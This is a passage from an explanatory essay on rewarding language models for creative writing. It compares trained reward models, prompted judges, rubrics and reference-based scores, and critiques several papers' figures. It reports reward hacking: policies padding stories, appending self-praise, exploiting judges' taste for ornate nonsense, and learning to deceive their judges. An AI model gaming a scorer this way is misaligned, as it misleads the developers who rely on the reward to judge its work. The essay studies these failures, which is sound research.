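| Trained scalar model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Trained generative model, letter only | 78% |
| Trained generative model, reasoning first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, prompted | 58% |

With 2,480 test pairs, sampling error is only about one percentage point, too small to explain the trained models' lead over Claude on this test. A Llama model trained on preference pairs also beat a Llama model of the same size that was only prompted, by 20 points. The prompted models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so a current one might do better.

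Adding reasoning made the generative model worse. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces noise when the subject is a story. However, they had trained the model to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which is right only 70% of the time, so another possible explanation is that the model learned GPT-4.1's errors.

### Training the reasoning on human verdicts

A reward model from Alibaba offers some support for that explanation, because its training continued after the imitation stage. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, reinforcement learning for creative storytelling (RLCS). The task is to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations and recorded which one was better, but not why.

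To supply the missing reasons, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair, once with the continuations in their original order and once with them swapped. The researchers kept a pair only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, which left about 1,400 pairs. In the first stage of training, the reward model learned to imitate the analyses of these pairs.

This leaves out every pair on which Gemini and the screenwriters disagreed, and those pairs are the most informative about the screenwriters' taste. They return in the second stage, which uses GRPO. The reward model writes several analyses of each pair, and an analysis earns +1 if it ends in the screenwriter's choice and −1 if it doesn't. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts are weighted by 1.5 and confident correct verdicts by 0.5, so training concentrates on what the model hasn't yet learned. The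 researchers also added pairs on which several commercial models agreed regardless of which story came first. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a muddled analysis that ends in the right letter is rewarded as much as a sound one, and a guess is right half the time.

On 500 test pairs that screenwriters had labelled, the largest version scored 63.1% after imitation and 68.3% after the second stage. Gemini, its teacher, scored 60.0%, Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%, and a scalar model of the same size 54.1%. The margin of error with 500 pairs is about four points either way, so the lead over the scalar model is secure and the lead over Claude is borderline. As on LitBench, imitation left the student two or three points above its teacher. Training against human verdicts then added five more. LitBench's reasoning model may therefore have underperformed because its training stopped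 at imitation, not because of reasoning itself.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the screenwriters. The main text gives them the central role, but an appendix describes the preference data as annotations from models such as Gemini and Claude.

To score a group of drafts, Li and colleagues pick one at random as a reference and use the reward model to compare each of the others with it. The reference gets 0, drafts that beat it get +1, and drafts that lose to it get −1. This needs only seven comparisons for eight drafts, but a superb draft gets the same reward as one that barely beats the reference.

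The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter policy this way and had people compare its stories with others on 300 new prompts. People preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25%, with the rest tied. That test favours the trained policy, which had trained on about 5,000 examples in the same format. A more informative comparison changed only the reward model. The policy trained with the generative scorer won 62.7% of the time against one trained with the scalar scorer. But the scalar scorer was barely more accurate than chance, so the result shows that a policy benefits from a more accurate scorer, but not that written reasoning caused the improvement.

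### Pairs that assume people write better

Screenwriters' time is expensive. For *StoryAlign*, researchers at Tsinghua University made roughly 100,000 pairs without asking raters to compare the stories in each one.

| Pairs | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| About 6,000 | Human story with more readers | Similar human story with fewer readers |
| About 30,000 | Human story | The same story after a language model rewrote part of it |
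| About 10,000 | Machine story written with the human original to hand | Machine story written without it |
| The rest | Machine story that a larger model preferred or wrote | Another machine story |

The 30,000 rewriting pairs depend on the assumption that the human version is better, which the researchers checked on 20 samples. Even if the human version was better in all 20, a check of that size can't rule out an error rate of 14%, or about 4,000 wrong labels. The paper describes the rewrites as deliberately flawed, but some of its example instructions ask the model to make a passage more poetic or to add inner conflict that makes it more vivid, so the main reason to call those rewrites worse is that a machine wrote them.

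A reward model could fit such labels just by recognising machine prose, perhaps from stock phrases or sentences of similar length, and ignore whether the plot makes sense. Something like this happened in an early version, for which the researchers used human stories as the winners. It chose the right story less than 30% of the time on a test where guessing gives 25%, and they suspected that it had learned superficial features of the language. To avoid this, they made the 10,000 continuation pairs, in which a machine wrote both stories.

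The same question applies to the test. StoryRMB, the benchmark in *StoryAlign*, has 1,133 items, each with one correct story and three others. The correct story was written by a human in 509 items according to an appendix, but in about 250 according to the introduction. The researchers assumed the human story was the best, asked annotators only to confirm it, and dropped 91 items on which the annotators were unsure. A program that always recognized human prose and guessed on every other item would score 59% using the appendix's count, or 42% using the introduction's. The early model scored below both figures, so it must have learned something narrower than the difference between human and machine writing.

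The final model, StoryReward, scored 75.0%, against 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the existing models. When the researchers replaced the 30,000 rewriting pairs with machine-labelled ones, accuracy fell to 69.9%. The rewriting pairs may teach quality, or a human style that much of the benchmark rewards. The stories StoryReward picked also had more uneven sentence lengths than the correct answers, by about 12% on the paper's measure. *StoryAlign* suggests that the model may treat unevenness as a sign of quality. If it does, a policy could earn reward by mixing fragments with very long sentences.

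The paper acknowledges that StoryReward is weaker when all the candidate stories are machine-written, as they are during training, when every draft comes from the policy. A more relevant test had a language model write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises and had people rank them. StoryReward's pick ranked below another reward model's pick in fewer than 30% of comparisons. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close StoryReward's pick came to the best of the 16.

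### Pairs from a professional's edits

A paragraph and its edited version make a tighter comparison than two separate stories, because both follow the same writing instruction and differ mostly in what the editor thought worth changing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by experts. The edited paragraph is treated as the preferred version, and each version also has a quality score from 1 to 10. However, a passage of 150 to 400 words has little plot, so these pairs can teach a model about sentences but hardly anything about endings.

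The researchers trained models to choose between two paragraphs, to score one paragraph, or to do both. They tested the models on 4,729 judgements from five datasets, four labelled by experts and one by crowd workers. Their best model was right 74% of the time, while prompted models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, were right close to 50% of the time. In a separate trial, nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's choices 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.2% when the model's two scores were more than a point apart, so a larger gap is some reason to trust the choice more.

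### Pairs matched for correctness and length

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in which preferences were meant to depend only on taste. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, ranging from fantasy to product manuals. A filter removed texts with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not very different.

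The paper's headline result is that scalar reward models average 52.7%, prompted judges average 53.9%, and generative reward models that reason first reach 81.8%. These numbers aren't comparable, because the 52.7% covers four models in two languages, while the 81.8% is the best generative model's result in English alone. The other five generative results range from 50.3% to 73.3%, and all six average 64.6%. Two of the generative models have 7 billion parameters and write out their reasoning, yet in English one scored 81.8% and the other 56.8%, so reasoning can't explain the gap between them.

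The scalar average is also unreliable. One of the four models, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on poetry is weak evidence about scalar models trained on stories. Its English results are also identical to those of a much larger model in every genre but one. That looks like a copying error, in which case the average is wrong by an unknown amount. Some of the wild swings between genres that the paper stresses come from tiny samples. Nearly every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, so the model that fell to 18.2% probably got two of 11 poems right.

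The texts in each pair are also not very closely matched for length. The lengths of the winning English texts have a standard deviation of 1,802, compared with 593 for the losing ones. If the two texts in each pair were close in length, those spreads would be nearly equal. A scorer could still improve its accuracy by favouring texts of unusual length.

The benchmark does support the narrower conclusion that a general-purpose reward model can be close to useless for choosing between two competent pieces of writing. On English fiction, the scalar models scored between 34% and 63%, although the lowest figure comes from the suspect rows.

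### What 78% accuracy means

A reward model cannot reach perfect accuracy when raters disagree. If 64% of readers prefer one story of a pair, two random readers will agree 54% of the time, which is roughly how often general readers agreed about the prompted passages in the MFA comparison. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single reader's vote only 64% of the time. For the trained readers in that comparison, who agreed about 70% of the time, the corresponding upper limit is 82%. These limits hold even if some pairs divide readers more than others. A reported accuracy of 78% would therefore be suspiciously high if each label were one general reader's vote, though with trained readers it would be close to the best possible.

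LitBench's labels come from many votes and exclude near-ties, so its accuracy ceiling is higher, though nobody knows by how much. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a scorer that judged 85% of pairs correctly would appear to judge only 78% correctly. A bias that the training and test votes share, such as a taste for jokes, makes the scorer look better than it is.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which pairs it is tested on. Fein and colleagues tested their best LitBench model on five datasets assembled by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four. On the pairs from expert edits it scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing. *StoryAlign* reports that the reward model trained on expert edits scored 24.0% on StoryRMB, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained on Reddit votes and on paragraph edits seem to have learned quite different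 standards for good writing.

A policy's drafts also give the reward model new pairs to judge. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their scalar model to pick the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred the story the model scored higher only 56.4% of the time, though the extremes should be easy to tell apart. If these readers agreed as rarely as the general readers in the MFA comparison, even a perfect scorer would have reached only about 64%, so the model achieved somewhat under half of the possible gain over guessing. In the first version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) gave similar figures and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance on the same stories, despite scoring 73% on the Reddit pairs.

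Correlation across many prompts can be a more misleading measure of agreement than accuracy on pairs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 general chat prompts with four answers each. Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, mostly because it gave higher scores on prompts that tended to get good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and using the judge to pick the best of four achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought. GRPO also depends on comparisons within one prompt, so a scorer for fiction should be tested on several drafts of one story by one model.

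### The errors a policy can find

Even then, accuracy measures only how often a scorer is wrong, not what its errors have in common. Scattered errors do limited harm because they raise the scores of some drafts and lower those of others, so they don't push training in a consistent direction. Errors that all favour the same feature do more harm because they steer training towards that feature.

Suppose one draft in 100 ends with a character explaining the moral, and the scorer overrates such endings by 0.8 points. Only about 2% of random pairs include such a draft, so the error can lower the scorer's accuracy by at most about two percentage points. But with the penalty on drift at β = 0.1, an extra 0.8 points makes a draft about 3,000 times as probable, as in the earlier example. If the drafts are otherwise equal, those that explain the moral go from 1% to about 97% of the ideal policy's output.

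A scorer with 80% accuracy and one systematic fault could be a worse reward than one with 75% accuracy and scattered errors, and researchers have found accurate scorers that train worse policies. LitBench also contains no story longer than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), so the 78% accuracy measured on it doesn't cover longer stories. In the story-writing run of Baldo and colleagues, the policy learned to write stories of well over 2,000 words, with repeated confrontations and one epilogue after another, and their reward model ranked some of these above more focused drafts for the same prompt. LitBench balances story lengths, which guards against one version of this problem, but a policy trained on its reward model still exploited another weakness and drifted towards a single theme.

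## Scoring with a prompted judge, a rubric or a reference text

Preference pairs are expensive to collect, and a reward model trained on them can fail on stories unlike those in the pairs. Developers can instead ask a general language model to grade each draft, give that model a written list of criteria to check, or compare the draft with something a person has already written. The score is still a proxy for quality, but the developer's taste now shapes it through the prompt, the criteria or the choice of reference text instead of through votes.

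### A judge in place of a reward model

A *judge* is a general language model that is prompted to grade texts but not specially trained for the task. Software puts the request and the draft into the prompt, adds an instruction such as "rate the literary quality from 1 to 10", and takes the mark from the reply as the reward. This is quick to set up, and a developer who dislikes the results can edit the instruction and start again. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, automate the editing with a second model that keeps refining the judge's prompt during training, because a policy can learn to exploit the flaws of a fixed prompt.

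Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists several well-known faults of judges. A judge may favour the text it reads first, longer texts, its own output and certain scores. The preference for certain scores can stall GRPO. If a judge gives all the drafts of a story 7 out of 10, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with a trained reward model on a modest creative task, writing Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or the purchase of a car. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The judge scored each greeting 1 or 0. To improve the judge's instructions, the researchers had one model write poor greetings that were hard to tell from good ones. When the judge mislabelled a greeting, another model diagnosed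 the mistake and suggested a correction.

Trained evaluators then decided whether the finished models' greetings were acceptable:

| Training | Acceptable, frequent requests | Acceptable, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen model | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitation of examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge's reward | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
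| Imitation, then judge's reward | 93.0% | 90.2% |

The judge and the reward model are tied on quality, although the paper concludes that the judge produces better writing. The judge's lead is only 0.4 points on frequent requests and 1.2 on ordinary ones. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, so each figure is probably based on 500 greetings, which would give such a difference a standard error of about 1.5 points. The lead also depends on comparing policies that had different starting points. When both began with imitation, the reward model came out ahead, by 1.6 and 1.0 points respectively.

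The judge does have practical advantages. It worked from the start, while training with the reward model converged only when imitation came first. The judge also needed a much simpler set-up. Wei and colleagues built the reward model's 7,896 preference pairs with a committee of language models, in which one argued for a greeting, another argued against it, a third decided and a fourth reviewed the decision. Both rewards therefore came largely from language models' opinions, so the study doesn't show whether a judge could replace human raters.

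The committee's verdicts also depended heavily on how the model was prompted. The researchers tested the committee on 1,000 good greetings, which people had often clicked on and copied, and 1,000 bad ones, which people had mostly ignored. The full committee classified 87.6% of them correctly. Without the member that argued in a greeting's favour, it recognised only 7.4% of the good ones. Without the member that argued against, it approved every good greeting and 999 of the bad ones, a count calculated from the reported precision.

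The judge was lenient. It approved 97.7% of the good greetings but also, by the same calculation, about 27% of the bad ones. A yes-or-no reward also becomes less informative as the policy improves. If 95% of drafts pass, all the drafts in a group of eight will pass about two times in three, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. That may be fine for greetings, which only need to be acceptable, but a model trained this way to write stories would gain little reward by becoming better than acceptable.

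### Ornate nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how GPT models rate literary quality. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, he began with three plain sentences: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate the sentences out of 10. He repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest at the time.

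The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated example begins, "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum." The Star doesn't give the average marks, so the size of the preference is unclear. Any such preference is still worrying for training, because adding a word like "eschaton" to a sentence is far easier than improving a plot, and a policy rewarded by such a judge would probably learn to add ornate words first.

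Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed that GPT's responses described some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He inferred that somebody at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them, but the phrases could also have reached a later model through its training text. Either way, recognising particular phrases wouldn't remove a general preference for ornate prose, and anyone repeating the test should write new sentences.

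The work had not been peer reviewed when The Star's article appeared. It also tested sentences, which are a poor substitute for stories. A judge may treat an isolated line as experimental verse, though the same line would look absurd in the middle of a domestic drama. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, also doubts that people are so different from language models. That is easy to check by giving the same sentences to human raters. If crowd workers liked them too, that would be another reason to distrust their votes, but it would hardly make the judge a better scorer.

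Another experiment suggests that judges' scores don't depend only on vocabulary. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged pieces of writing in different ways and measured how far a model's quality scores fell. Damaging structure lowered scores by 2.8 points and damaging voice by 2.3, while simplifying vocabulary lowered them by 0.41, with a reported uncertainty of 0.46. Moëll calls the vocabulary effect an order of magnitude smaller than the others, but it is closer to a sixth or a seventh of their size, and may be zero.

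The two results are compatible, because Moëll removed fancy words from texts that still had a good structure and voice, while Heilig added them to a text that had almost nothing else. A judge could score a well-made story highly despite its plain vocabulary and still give extra marks for ornament. Asking the judge to explain its scores isn't a reliable way to check this, because Moëll also found that the models' stated reasons don't always match how they score.

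### Do judges prefer their own stories?

Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used an existing collection of stories by 153 people, who had to write four to six sentences that included three given words. Each model wrote 1,071 stories to the same prompts, then rated both its own stories and the human ones for creativity. Both models rated their own stories higher, and their ratings of the human stories differed from those of the four people who had originally rated them.

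The researchers also looked for features that predicted the ratings. For stories written by people, whether rated by people or models, the best predictors came from a map of how the concepts in a story connect. When the models rated their own stories, emotional words mattered more than those connections. The models seem to have judged the two kinds of text by different standards.

These ratings don't quite prove self-preference, because each model rated human stories and its own but not the other model's. GPT-3.5 might have rated Sonnet's stories just as highly, in which case its preference would be for machine prose in general. The machine stories might also have been better in ways the models could detect.

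Newer work with more combinations supports the first of these alternatives. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers at Meta removed a section from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. A judge then compared the replacement with the original, in both orders. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judge preferred the machine's section between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the combination, so the machine usually won even when one company's model judged the other's writing. Choosing a judge from a different company may remove some bias, but evidently much remains.

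Labels can bias a judge the other way, toward text it is told a human wrote. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people and 13 models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, alongside versions by GPT-4. The passages were shown without labels, with correct labels and with false ones. Both the people and the models preferred passages labelled as human. A developer can avoid this bias by not telling the judge who wrote the text. The preference for machine prose is harder to remove because the evidence of authorship is in the prose itself.

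In GRPO, a judge's preference for machine prose would cancel out if it raised the scores of all the policy's drafts equally. But if some drafts have more of the machine-prose features that the judge scores highly, the optimiser will reinforce those drafts. In experiments, policies trained against judges have learned to deceive them.

### Turning criteria into a number

A *rubric* replaces the request for an overall mark with a list of criteria. For a detective story, the list might ask whether the murderer appears before the last chapter, whether the clues allow a reader to solve the crime, and whether the detective's reasoning is sound. The judge checks each criterion, and software combines the results:

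r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each c is 1 if the draft meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight the developer gives that criterion. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list and give one mark, deciding for itself how much each criterion counts.

A rubric's narrow questions are easier to answer than "is this good?", and they let a developer see which criterion earned a draft its reward. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* offers some evidence from medicine that rubrics also help in training. On the benchmark HealthBench-1k, a model trained with rubrics scored 0.3194, compared with 0.2489 for one trained on overall ratings. However, HealthBench itself grades answers against rubrics, so the test resembled the training. It is also easier to list what a medical answer must mention than what a story needs, because an ending that would ruin one plot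 may suit another.

A criterion's influence on training depends on how much the drafts differ on it, as well as on its weight. If every draft meets a criterion, or none does, it has no effect on any advantage, however large its weight. A criterion with a small weight that half the drafts meet can therefore steer the policy more than one with a large weight that they all meet. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, address this by shifting the training reward towards criteria that the current policy can learn from, while keeping the human weights for evaluation. This makes better use of the drafts, but it can't reward a quality that the rubric leaves out.

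Adding up scores for different criteria also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Wei and colleagues' rubric for evaluating greetings gives 30% of the weight to language, 30% to creativity, 15% each to emotional resonance and cultural appropriateness, and 10% to richness of content. Evaluators mark each from 1 to 3, and a weighted average of at least 2 counts as acceptable. A greeting with 3 for language, 1 for creativity and 2 for everything else averages exactly 2, so it passes and counts for as much as a greeting with full marks.

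### What developers disclose

Breunig (2025), in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, observes that people who can't measure what they care about usually settle for whatever proxy is available. Most companies say little about how they reward writing, but Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, has been more open. Its 2025 technical report describes a *self-critique rubric reward* for tasks without a checkable answer, including creative ones. The model writes several answers, and a version of the same model uses rubrics to compare them in pairs.

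Under Moonshot's core rubrics, an answer should be clear and relevant, keep the conversation fluent and engaging, and stay objective and grounded. Other rubrics forbid it to open by praising the user or the question, or to explain why it is a good answer. Without these rules, a policy could earn reward by flattering the user or praising its own answers. Moonshot also trains the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that this will improve its judgement on subjective tasks too.

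These rules describe a good assistant and fit fiction badly. An unreliable narrator, for example, is deliberately neither clear nor objective. Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even where a question is ambiguous. The model also grades its own writing, which risks the self-preference that Haim and colleagues looked for, although here it compares only its own drafts with one another.

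Later reports show the practice spreading but give fewer details. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 (2026) describes several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task, meant to keep the policy from adapting to just one. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 (2025) says that a generative reward model scores general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Neither report gives enough detail to work out what a short story needs to score well, so outsiders can't check whether the rubrics reward good fiction or just orderly prose.

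### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

Rubrics written by a model can make a judge's bias worse. In the Meta experiments, GPT-5.6 also generated criteria for each missing section of a paper, and with those criteria the machine's version scored higher every time. Novaknown reports that Meta attributes this to the rubrics rewarding breadth and surface fluency and penalising human authors for deliberate omissions. This is a concern for using the method on fiction, where much depends on what a writer leaves unsaid.

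To fix this, Meta revises the instructions for generating rubrics until they produce rubrics that score expert passages above machine ones. It then trains a policy against those rubrics, looks for weaknesses in the improved policy's writing, and repeats the process. In a preliminary check, Meta revised the instructions using sections from eight papers and validated them on sections from five others. In the validation papers, the machine sections scored 4.2 points higher than the human ones before revision, and the human sections scored 2.76 points higher after seven rounds.

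The researchers then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the best version scored at least 9.60 on all three learned rubrics. On stories, training raised the score from 2.8 to 8.2, and the next-best model scored 6.8. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes the smaller gain partly to the limits of the judge that supplied the training rewards.

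Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem". The human evidence for this is 38 comparisons in which the judges didn't know which model had written which text. The researchers preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons, and readers preferred the trained model's stories in 19 of 20.

A score of 19 to 1 is hard to dismiss, even from such a small test. If the two models wrote equally good stories and the judgements were independent, the trained model would do that well about once in 50,000 tests. But the readers compared its stories only with those of the model it had started from, which had scored just 2.8 out of 10 on the rubric. For comparisons with human stories and the strongest commercial models, Meta relies on scores from its own learned rubrics, which the researchers acknowledge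 may still favour their model.

Like *StoryAlign*, the method also assumes that the human version is better, so a revised rubric may only describe how human writing differs from machine writing. But a developer can read a rubric's criteria and remove any that reward the wrong thing, which isn't possible with a reward model's parameters.

### Rewarding overlap with a reference

Before prompted judges were good enough to use, researchers often scored a text by counting the words it shared with a human one. Researchers in translation and summarisation had used such measures for years. The classic warning for fiction is *No Metrics Are Perfect*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to write stories for sequences of photographs. They trained it to maximise METEOR, which matches a text's words with those of a reference and also counts stems and synonyms.

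The policy learned to write sentences such as "We had a great time to have a lot of the." It averaged 40.2 on METEOR, about five points higher than models that wrote normal stories. Common words like *the*, *to* and *of* appear in almost any reference, so using them everywhere produced matches. Conversely, the researchers saw coherent, relevant stories score near zero on other overlap measures because they used different words from the references.

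The policy maximised its METEOR score with text that nobody would mistake for a story. Few researchers would now train a story writer on METEOR, but the failure still matters because it shows that a reward can have little to do with how a text reads.

### Rewarding a plan for the chapter it predicts

A reward can be based on a human text without counting the words that the output shares with it. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trains a language model to read condensed information about a book's story so far, reason about it and write a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on whether the plan helps a second language model, which is not trained further, predict the book's real next chapter.

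The measure is *perplexity*. For a chapter y of n tokens, given information x, it is

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/n) log π(y | x) )

where π is the unchanged model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 12 equally likely ones. The improvement due to a plan a is

I = ( 1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x) ) × 100

If the plan lowers the perplexity from 12.0 to 11.7, that is a 2.5% improvement. The percentage is small because perplexity is an average over tokens, most of which a plan hardly affects. Over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, the same improvement makes the whole text about 10²² times as probable.

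The method can compute a reward from any published novel, without raters or a judge. It also avoids a weakness of METEOR, which a policy can exploit by filling its prose with common words. The scored words are always the novelist's own, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing a plan that makes those words less surprising.

For the test, the unchanged model wrote new chapters from the plans, and people compared the chapters in pairs. On almost every measure, they preferred chapters written from the trained policy's plans to chapters based on untrained reasoning and to chapters from models tuned by imitation. The advantage was larger for science fiction and fantasy. This preference is more persuasive than a rise in the reward, because people judged finished chapters and the reward had never measured their preferences.

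But the reward is based on only one continuation, the published one. If a novelist sends the heroine to Lisbon, a plan that keeps her at home to confront her brother will score badly, even if it would make a better book. Dull published chapters serve as targets just as brilliant ones do. The method also improves only the planning, so the quality of the sentences still depends on the unchanged model.

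### One ending under three scorers

Take again the story of the widower who sells his house. Suppose that a novelist ended it like this:

> He put the keys on the kitchen table. Then he moved them to the windowsill, where she used to leave hers.

A policy writes two other endings. The first is ornate:

> He set the keys on the table, and grief pooled like amber light in the hollow cathedral of his heart. A house, he understood, was only memory with walls.

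The second is plain:

> Before the buyers came, he oiled the gate. It had squeaked for thirty years, and she always said she liked to hear him coming.

Many trained readers would prefer the plain ending, in which the man silences a sound that his wife loved and the reader has to work out what that means. A judge with the preferences that Heilig found might give the ornate ending 8 out of 10 and the plain one 6 (these scores are invented), because it would count the cathedral in the ornate ending's favour and miss what the gate meant to the couple.

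Now give the judge a rubric of the kind that a model might write:

| Criterion | Weight | Ornate ending | Plain ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The widower is leaving the house | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The passage tells the reader what he feels | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The passage uses figurative language | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The passage avoids stock phrases | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The plain ending loses three points for leaving the feeling unsaid, which is its main strength. The first and second criteria have the largest weight, but the first doesn't separate the endings because both meet it.

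One simple way to compare a draft with the novelist's text is to measure the share of the novelist's 21 words that the draft also contains, counting a repeated word only as many times as it appears in both texts. The ornate ending has eight of them, or 38%, mainly because it also mentions keys and a table. The plain ending has five, or 24%. The string "he to the on the he to the she" has nine, or 43%. METEOR takes more account of word order, but similar strings still scored well on it.

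Gurung and Lapata's reward would give that string a low score, because it is useless as a plan. But a plan in which the widower leaves his keys behind would still score higher than one in which he oils the gate, however good the gate scene might be, because the plan with the keys helps much more in predicting the novelist's sentences.

All three scorers rate the ornate ending higher, so averaging them wouldn't help. Each does so because of a different mistake, so their agreement doesn't confirm the result. The rubric is the easiest to repair. If the second criterion rewarded letting the reader infer his feelings without being told, the plain ending would earn those three points and the ornate one would lose them, making the totals 8 to 5 in the plain ending's favour. But the developer has to know that leaving his feelings unstated is what makes the ending good, and the new criterion would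 be wrong for a story whose narrator ought to speak his mind.

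## Choosing the optimiser, the limit on drift and the stopping point

Every scorer makes mistakes, and the training settings determine how strongly those mistakes affect the policy. The developer decides whether the scorer marks drafts one at a time or compares them, whether to combine several rewards, how strongly to penalise drift from the starting model, how large a scorer to use and how many steps to train for. These decisions affect one another. For example, with a better scorer, the developer can train for longer before the writing starts to get worse.

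### Marks or comparisons

GRPO needs a number for each draft, but a generative reward model that compares two texts gives only a verdict. *RRC* (2026) describes a common way to turn verdicts into numbers. The reward model compares each draft with a reference text, and the probability it assigns to the draft winning becomes the reward.

The reward can also come from comparing drafts with one another. In one version of *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), the scorer compares every pair of drafts, and each draft's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Knockout tournaments need fewer comparisons. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a set-up in which eight drafts go through three tournaments, with a fresh draw each time.

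| Method, for eight drafts of one story | Calls to the scorer |
|---|---|
| Compare seven drafts with the eighth | 7 |
| Mark each draft separately | 8 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 |
| Compare every pair | 28 |

*UniCreative* (2026), a method for training models on both long and short creative pieces, uses comparisons partly to reduce reward hacking such as padding.

Some evidence for this comes from Alibaba, where Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model on Chinese writing tasks. Their scorer writes criteria for the request, critiques two drafts against them and gives each draft a mark from 0 to 10. A draft earns +1 if it beats the reference, a randomly chosen draft from the same group, and −1 otherwise. These rewards serve directly as the advantages. Li and colleagues later used almost the same rewards for story continuations.

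Each reward depends heavily on luck. The third-best draft of 16 gets −1 if the reference is the best or second best. The luck averages out over many prompts, but an unusually good or bad reference gives nearly every draft the same reward, which teaches the policy little. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a group of 16 drafts if 13 or more get the same reward. If the scorer ranked drafts consistently, this rule would discard seven in every 16 groups, after the policy had written all the drafts in them.

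For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with GRPO and a scalar reward model. They then measured the responses, including any passage at the end in which the model explained how well it had met the request:

| Model | Average length of response | Average length of appended explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero, trained with comparisons | 1,292 | 58 |
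| Alibaba's own model, fine-tuned on examples | 1,251 | 125 |

Appended explanations make up 22% of the average response from the model trained with the scalar scorer, and 4% of the average response from Writing-Zero. Even without these explanations, the scalar-scorer model's responses are about 18% longer than Writing-Zero's.

The policy with the scalar scorer also wrote much worse than Writing-Zero, and it began to produce gibberish early in training. An evaluator that Jia and colleagues had trained on human judgements of writing for their own test prompts gave it 2.83, against 3.84 for Writing-Zero. But a developer who chose between the two runs using WritingBench, a public test that a small language model marks out of 10, would have kept the worse model. WritingBench gave it 8.87, against 8.29 for Writing-Zero and 8.55 for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

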